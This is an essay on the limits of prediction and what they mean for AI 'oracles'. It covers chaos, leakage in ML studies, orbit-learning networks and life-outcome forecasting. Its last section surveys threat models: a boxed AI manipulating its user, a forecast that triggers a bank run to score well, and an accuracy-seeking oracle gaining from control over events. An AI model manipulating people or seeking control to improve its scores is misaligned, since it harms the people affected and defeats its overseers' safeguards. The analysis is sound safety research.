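In 1814, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature at one moment and could analyse them all, so that nothing about the future would be uncertain to it. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), the introduction to a series for the research group AI Impacts, argues that no physically possible intelligence could do this, because every measurement has some error and errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system.

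Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every *d* days. If the measurements start with an error *e*, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches *E*, it lasts for:

*t* = *d* × log₂(*E*/*e*)

Making measurements a million times more precise reduces the initial error *e* by the same factor, but extends the forecast by only about 20 doubling times, because 2²⁰ is about a million. In *Error growth and estimates of predictability from the ECMWF forecasting system*, Simmons, Mureau and Petroliagis (1995) estimated that small errors in a leading weather model double in about 1.5 days.

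| Improvement in measurements | Extra doubling times | Extra days of forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times finer | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 times finer | 10 | 15 |
| 1 million times finer | 20 | 30 |
| 1 billion times finer | 30 | 45 |

The real gains would be smaller, because errors in small features, such as single clouds, double much faster than errors in large weather systems and then spread to the larger systems. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this could set a limit on forecasting that no improvement in measurement would overcome. The essay *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* puts the limit for weather at about two weeks. According to Heninger and Johnson, current simulations do worse than historical averages after about ten days.

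Other systems become unpredictable much sooner. The same essay cites an estimate that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold with each collision. If a player knew the starting position to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the uncertainty would reach a centimetre after about 11 collisions.

Some features of a chaotic system can still be predicted. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer there than January. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might be better than people at predicting such statistics, but add that the statistics of some chaotic systems also change unpredictably.

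Single neurons and small neural networks can behave chaotically, but nobody knows whether the human brain as a whole amplifies atomic uncertainty into different behaviour. If it does, even a superintelligence would find it hard to gain precise, long-term control over a particular person.

A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Superintelligence is not omniscience* replies that people would ask a well-designed oracle for plans rather than for predictions of the unpredictable, and that it would look for plans that work without such predictions. An engineer can keep a building at 20°C by installing a thermostat, without predicting next month's weather. Similarly, a pinball player can't predict where the ball will be in ten bounces, but can correct its course whenever it reaches the flippers.

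This reply is convincing for problems where people can measure and correct as they go. It is also a reason to expect oracles to be less capable than agents in chaotic settings, because an agent can correct a plan continuously, while an oracle has to wait until someone brings new measurements and asks again.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies more broadly that the limits are real but would not stop a superintelligence from outsmarting people. The persuasion experiments described earlier fit this view, since the AI changed people's opinions without having to predict their exact words.

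### Leakage in science

Even where prediction is possible, researchers can overestimate its accuracy because leakage inflates scores in scientific studies that use machine learning, as it does in tests of forecasters on past events. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024.

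Some of these studies tested a model on its own training data. In others, the model had access to a stand-in for the answer. For example, a program that predicts high blood pressure from a list of a patient's medicines may only have learned which drugs treat it. Leakage can also occur when the test cases are not independent of the training cases or come from a different population than the one the paper makes claims about.

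A less obvious mistake is to choose a model's inputs before setting the test cases aside. Suppose a study has 20 patients, half of whom recover, and records 1,000 yes-or-no measurements for each patient, none of them related to recovery. By chance, about 21 of the measurements will match the outcome in at least 15 of the 20 patients. If the researchers keep those 21 and only then divide the patients into training and test groups, a model built on them will seem to work on the test group even though it is worthless.

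The count of 648 does not show how common leakage is, because the list only includes reviews that found errors. Rates within those reviews vary widely, with problems in 156 of 171 papers in a review of legal studies and 16 of 62 in one of radiology studies. AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* says the total is probably "a vast underestimate", because in many fields, researchers who look systematically find leakage in most of the papers they sample.

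Studies that predict civil wars show how leakage can support a conclusion that people already expect. *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* examined 12 papers whose authors had shared their data and code. It found errors in all four papers that claimed machine learning was better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, and in none of the others. Two of the four reused a dataset with missing values already filled in. Another filled in the missing values in the training and test data together, and the fourth used a model that included variables that stood in for the outcome.

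Once Kapoor and Narayanan had corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression in any of the four papers. The errors were visible only in the code, and reviewers who expected the newer methods to perform better would have had little reason to look for them. Kapoor and Narayanan don't accuse anyone of carelessness, and Narayanan reports several such failures in his own work. They also note that failing to reproduce a result does not prove the claim false.

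### Orbits without gravity

A predictor can pass a sound test without having the knowledge that people assume it used to answer. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

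Researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict each next position. The network's *R*² was above 0.9999 on solar systems outside its training data. *R*² measures how much better a predictor does than always guessing the average, where 0 means no better and 1 means perfect.

The researchers then tested what the network had learned by giving it a related task:

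1. They trained it a little further, on examples of the gravitational force on a planet. For our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces.
2. They asked it for the remaining forces, and its answers were poor.
3. They repeated the exercise with thousands of simulated solar systems and used a program to search for a short formula that fitted the network's answers.

Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass, which doesn't involve distance. For a simple comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law in all five samples.

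Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. Their networks nearly always chose legal moves, but when one had to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same moves. It had learned enough about the position to continue the game, which is all its training rewarded.

The difference between learning a pattern and learning the law behind it matters when conditions change. If half the Sun's mass vanished, a planet on a circular orbit would, by Newton's law, be moving just fast enough to escape. A predictor that had learned only to continue ellipses would still forecast the old orbit, despite its perfect record until then. Many questions for an oracle also involve changed conditions, because people want to know what would happen if they did something new.

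Two groups have since disputed what the experiment shows. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the format of the original network's data. Each coordinate was divided into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other, so its internal map of space was distorted. They trained new networks on continuous coordinates, added noise to make the networks robust, and varied how many past positions the networks could see. The table shows how accurately the researchers could read two kinds of quantity from the networks' internal states.

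| Past positions visible | Shape of the ellipse (*R*²) | Gravitational force (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.9 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.998 | About 0.9 |

Given a long history of positions, the network fitted an ellipse, as Kepler had. Two positions were too few to fit an ellipse, so with only those it represented the gravitational force instead. The networks with more history predicted better, so a developer who selected only for accuracy would have chosen Kepler's method. Liu's commentary *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* argues that Kepler's method is still a valid model of the world. People catch balls without solving Newton's equations, and when a system has only one task, several models may do it equally well.

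The other objection is that the test damaged what it was meant to measure. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi et al., 2026) repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and applied a linear probe to its internal states. The probe's estimates of the force correlated at 0.91 with the true values. After further training like that in the original study, the network's own answers correlated at only 0.05. The examples in this training all had stars of the same mass, and the network lost much of its information about speed and distance as it adapted to them.

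Internò and colleagues also found that further training could make a network seem to have learned more beforehand than it had. A network trained to simulate exploding stars predicted them badly, and a probe detected almost no trace of the stars' internal energy in the network. Further training raised the correlation with internal energy to 0.71, probably because the network learned to predict that energy during the test.

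These objections weaken the claim that the original network learned nothing about gravity, but they don't show that it would use what it learned on a new task. A probe can find information that a network doesn't use, which is why Vafa and colleagues chose their test. Even the formula that Internò and colleagues recovered contained an unexplained remainder alongside Newton's inverse-square term.

The results also come from small networks trained on a single subject. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects to calling such a network a "foundation model", a term for large models with many uses. Vafa and colleagues also gave a small version of the task to three leading language models of mid-2025, and most of the results were poor. But they tested only five solar systems, and they did not tell the models that the numbers to predict were forces. The test is therefore weak evidence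 about whether those models knew Newton's law, and weaker still about the models of late 2026.

### The lives of 4,242 families

Planets are easy to predict even without the right theory, while researchers have many theories about people's lives and still find them hard to predict. The Fragile Families study has followed thousands of American children born around 2000, and researchers have used its data in more than 750 journal articles. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, tested how well these data could predict what happened to individual families.

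The organisers gave 160 teams 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from a child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether the main carer had lost a job. They received the outcomes for half of the families to train their models. The organisers kept the final test data secret until the end, which ruled out the simplest kinds of leakage.

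The best predictions had an *R*² of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because *R*² uses squared errors, even these figures can make the predictions seem more accurate than they were. An *R*² of 0.2 reduces the typical error by about 11%, since √0.8 ≈ 0.89, and an *R*² of 0.05 reduces it by less than 3%.

An expert also chose four variables for a simple statistical model: the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. This model did almost as well as the best entries and better than many others. The teams used a wide range of methods, but their predictions were closer to each other than to the truth, and all the teams made large errors on the same few families.

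A theory can be right about groups but of little use for predicting what happens to individuals. Suppose 8% of families in one group face eviction and 4% in another group of the same size. That doubled risk could matter a great deal for policy, but predicting eviction from a family's group gives an *R*² of only about 0.007, and the best guess for every family is still that it will keep its home. Salganik and colleagues suggest three possibilities, without concluding that 750 articles were worthless: the field's understanding may be poor, prediction may be the wrong measure of it, or existing theories may be correct but not explain why lives are so hard to predict.

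Sara McLanahan, who helped lead the project, told Princeton SPIA (2020) that either luck plays a major role or social scientists' theories are missing important variables. Lundberg and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* by combining a mathematical analysis of the errors with long interviews with some of the families (40, according to a 2023 preprint). They concluded that researchers should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

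Lundberg and his colleagues divide prediction error into two parts. One part remains however well a model learns, because the data lack information that affected the outcome. Lundberg gave Nautilus the example of a parent's death after the last survey. The other part, learning error, arises when a model fails to find a pattern that is in the data. Data on more families or a better algorithm could reduce learning error but could not reveal the death.

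*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) objects to treating the first part as fixed. Researchers often call an error irreducible when it is irreducible only with the data they have, and new kinds of data are rapidly removing some of it. For instance, medical records might have shown that the parent was already ill. The poor results in 2020 therefore show the limits of one set of surveys, and an oracle with access to more records might do better. But the results are good evidence that a more sophisticated method can't make up for missing information.

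### Answers that feel like understanding

Confidence in a predictor can also change what people believe about themselves. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, reviewed the roles that scientists propose for AI. One is the "oracle", which searches and summarises research papers and suggests hypotheses. They warn of three illusions that might affect scientists who rely on AI:

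- **Explanatory depth:** they think they understand something better than they do, because they have an AI's account of it.
- **Exploratory breadth:** they think they are considering every testable hypothesis, when they are considering only those that suit AI tools.
- **Objectivity:** they think the AI has no point of view, although its training data and developers have given it one.

The paper bases its argument on earlier psychology and studies of science, and does not measure how often scientists fall for these illusions. More recent experiments on students, programmers and members of the public are mostly relevant to the illusion of explanatory depth.

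In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues had 246 people answer 20 logic questions from an American law school entrance test with help from ChatGPT. They scored about three points higher than a comparison population that had taken the test without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. The three-point gain is less certain than the overestimate because the comparison population was not a randomly assigned control group.

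In a randomised experiment reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and later scored 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for those without one. Some people who asked the AI for explanations did well on the quiz, so how people use an assistant may matter more than whether they have one.

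*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a similar effect among nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary school students. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more problems than students without one, but scored 17% lower in a later exam without AI. They did not think they had learned less. A version of the chatbot that gave teacher-designed hints instead of full answers largely avoided the harm.

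None of these experiments involved experienced scientists or lasted for years. Losing a skill may not matter to someone who will always have a reliable assistant, just as few people now need to calculate square roots by hand. It matters more with an oracle, because one of the main safeguards is a reader who can reject bad answers. Someone who mistakes the oracle's explanation for their own understanding may think they have checked an answer when it only seems familiar.

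### Underrating predictors

Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students. The median superforecaster said 2035 and the median specialist said 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's 2025 review of the results, reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and specialists 8.6%.

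The institute found the same tendency in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), where it wrote that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Its own projection of when AI would match superforecasters also seems to have been a few months too late.

These forecasting errors concern benchmarks. A system's benchmark scores can rise faster than its usefulness, or rise because test questions leaked into its training data. Several questions about AI also depend on the same trend, so missing them all is weaker evidence of a general bias than missing several unrelated questions would be. Still, the forecasters erred in the same direction several times, and they included people with excellent records on other subjects.

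Builders who overrate an oracle may act on forecasts that are little better than guesses, while those who underrate it may approve safeguards that it can defeat. For example, the operators of a low-bandwidth oracle would probably allow messages that are too long if they judged the danger by how persuasive AI was in 2022.

### Which arguments about oracles need a near-perfect predictor?

The theory of oracles began with systems far more capable than any that existed, and some of its best-known stories assume extraordinary foresight. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes one in which an AI confined to a box says something that makes its user speak to the next person in a slightly different tone, starting a chain of events that no human could follow. The AI would have to predict the reactions of many people in succession accurately, with no chance to correct its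 course along the way. If those reactions amplify small differences, the plan would fail, just as a forecast of a pinball's path does.

Other arguments need much less.

| Argument | What the system must predict | Near-perfect foresight needed? |
|---|---|---|
| One remark sets off a long chain of events | Many people's reactions, in order | Yes |
| A coded profit forecast comes true to the penny | The owner's response and all that follows | Yes |
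| Beings inside a program influence the universal prior | A distant predictor's design and data | Very nearly |
| A forecast that causes a bank run gets the best score | Roughly how depositors respond | No |
| True but selective facts mislead readers | What typical readers find convincing | No |
| A predictor drifts towards outcomes it can cause | Nothing about its own influence | No |
| The best plan for a stated goal does other damage | The results that the score counts | No |

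In the newspaper's bank example, an AI that had settled on the honest forecast of 90% could find the best-scoring forecast by trial and error, knowing only that a higher forecast makes a run more likely. Krueger's learners, Kosoy's announcer of A or B and the statistical models that can harm patients don't even need to foresee their own effects.

Some safeguards also work well when prediction is imperfect. Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs do not require an arbitrarily intelligent oracle. In the formula for the counterfactual oracle's reward, chaos increases *v*, the variance of the outcome. This lowers the expected reward for every answer equally, so the best answer is still *m*, the expected outcome if nobody reads the forecast. A calibrated predictor can likewise report a 50% chance when it can't tell what will happen.

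Scientist AI's search for a fixed point is more vulnerable because it relies on estimates of how people would respond to forecasts that nobody has published. If those estimates are poor, the published forecast may be far from the true probability, even if the search worked as intended.

The limits of prediction may even strengthen the argument that an oracle aiming for accuracy would want control. If it had some power over events, it would gain most from controlling the ones it could not predict. Under the logarithmic score, making an event certain would raise the oracle's expected score by 0.69 if the event's chance was 50%, but by only 0.20 if its chance was already 95%.
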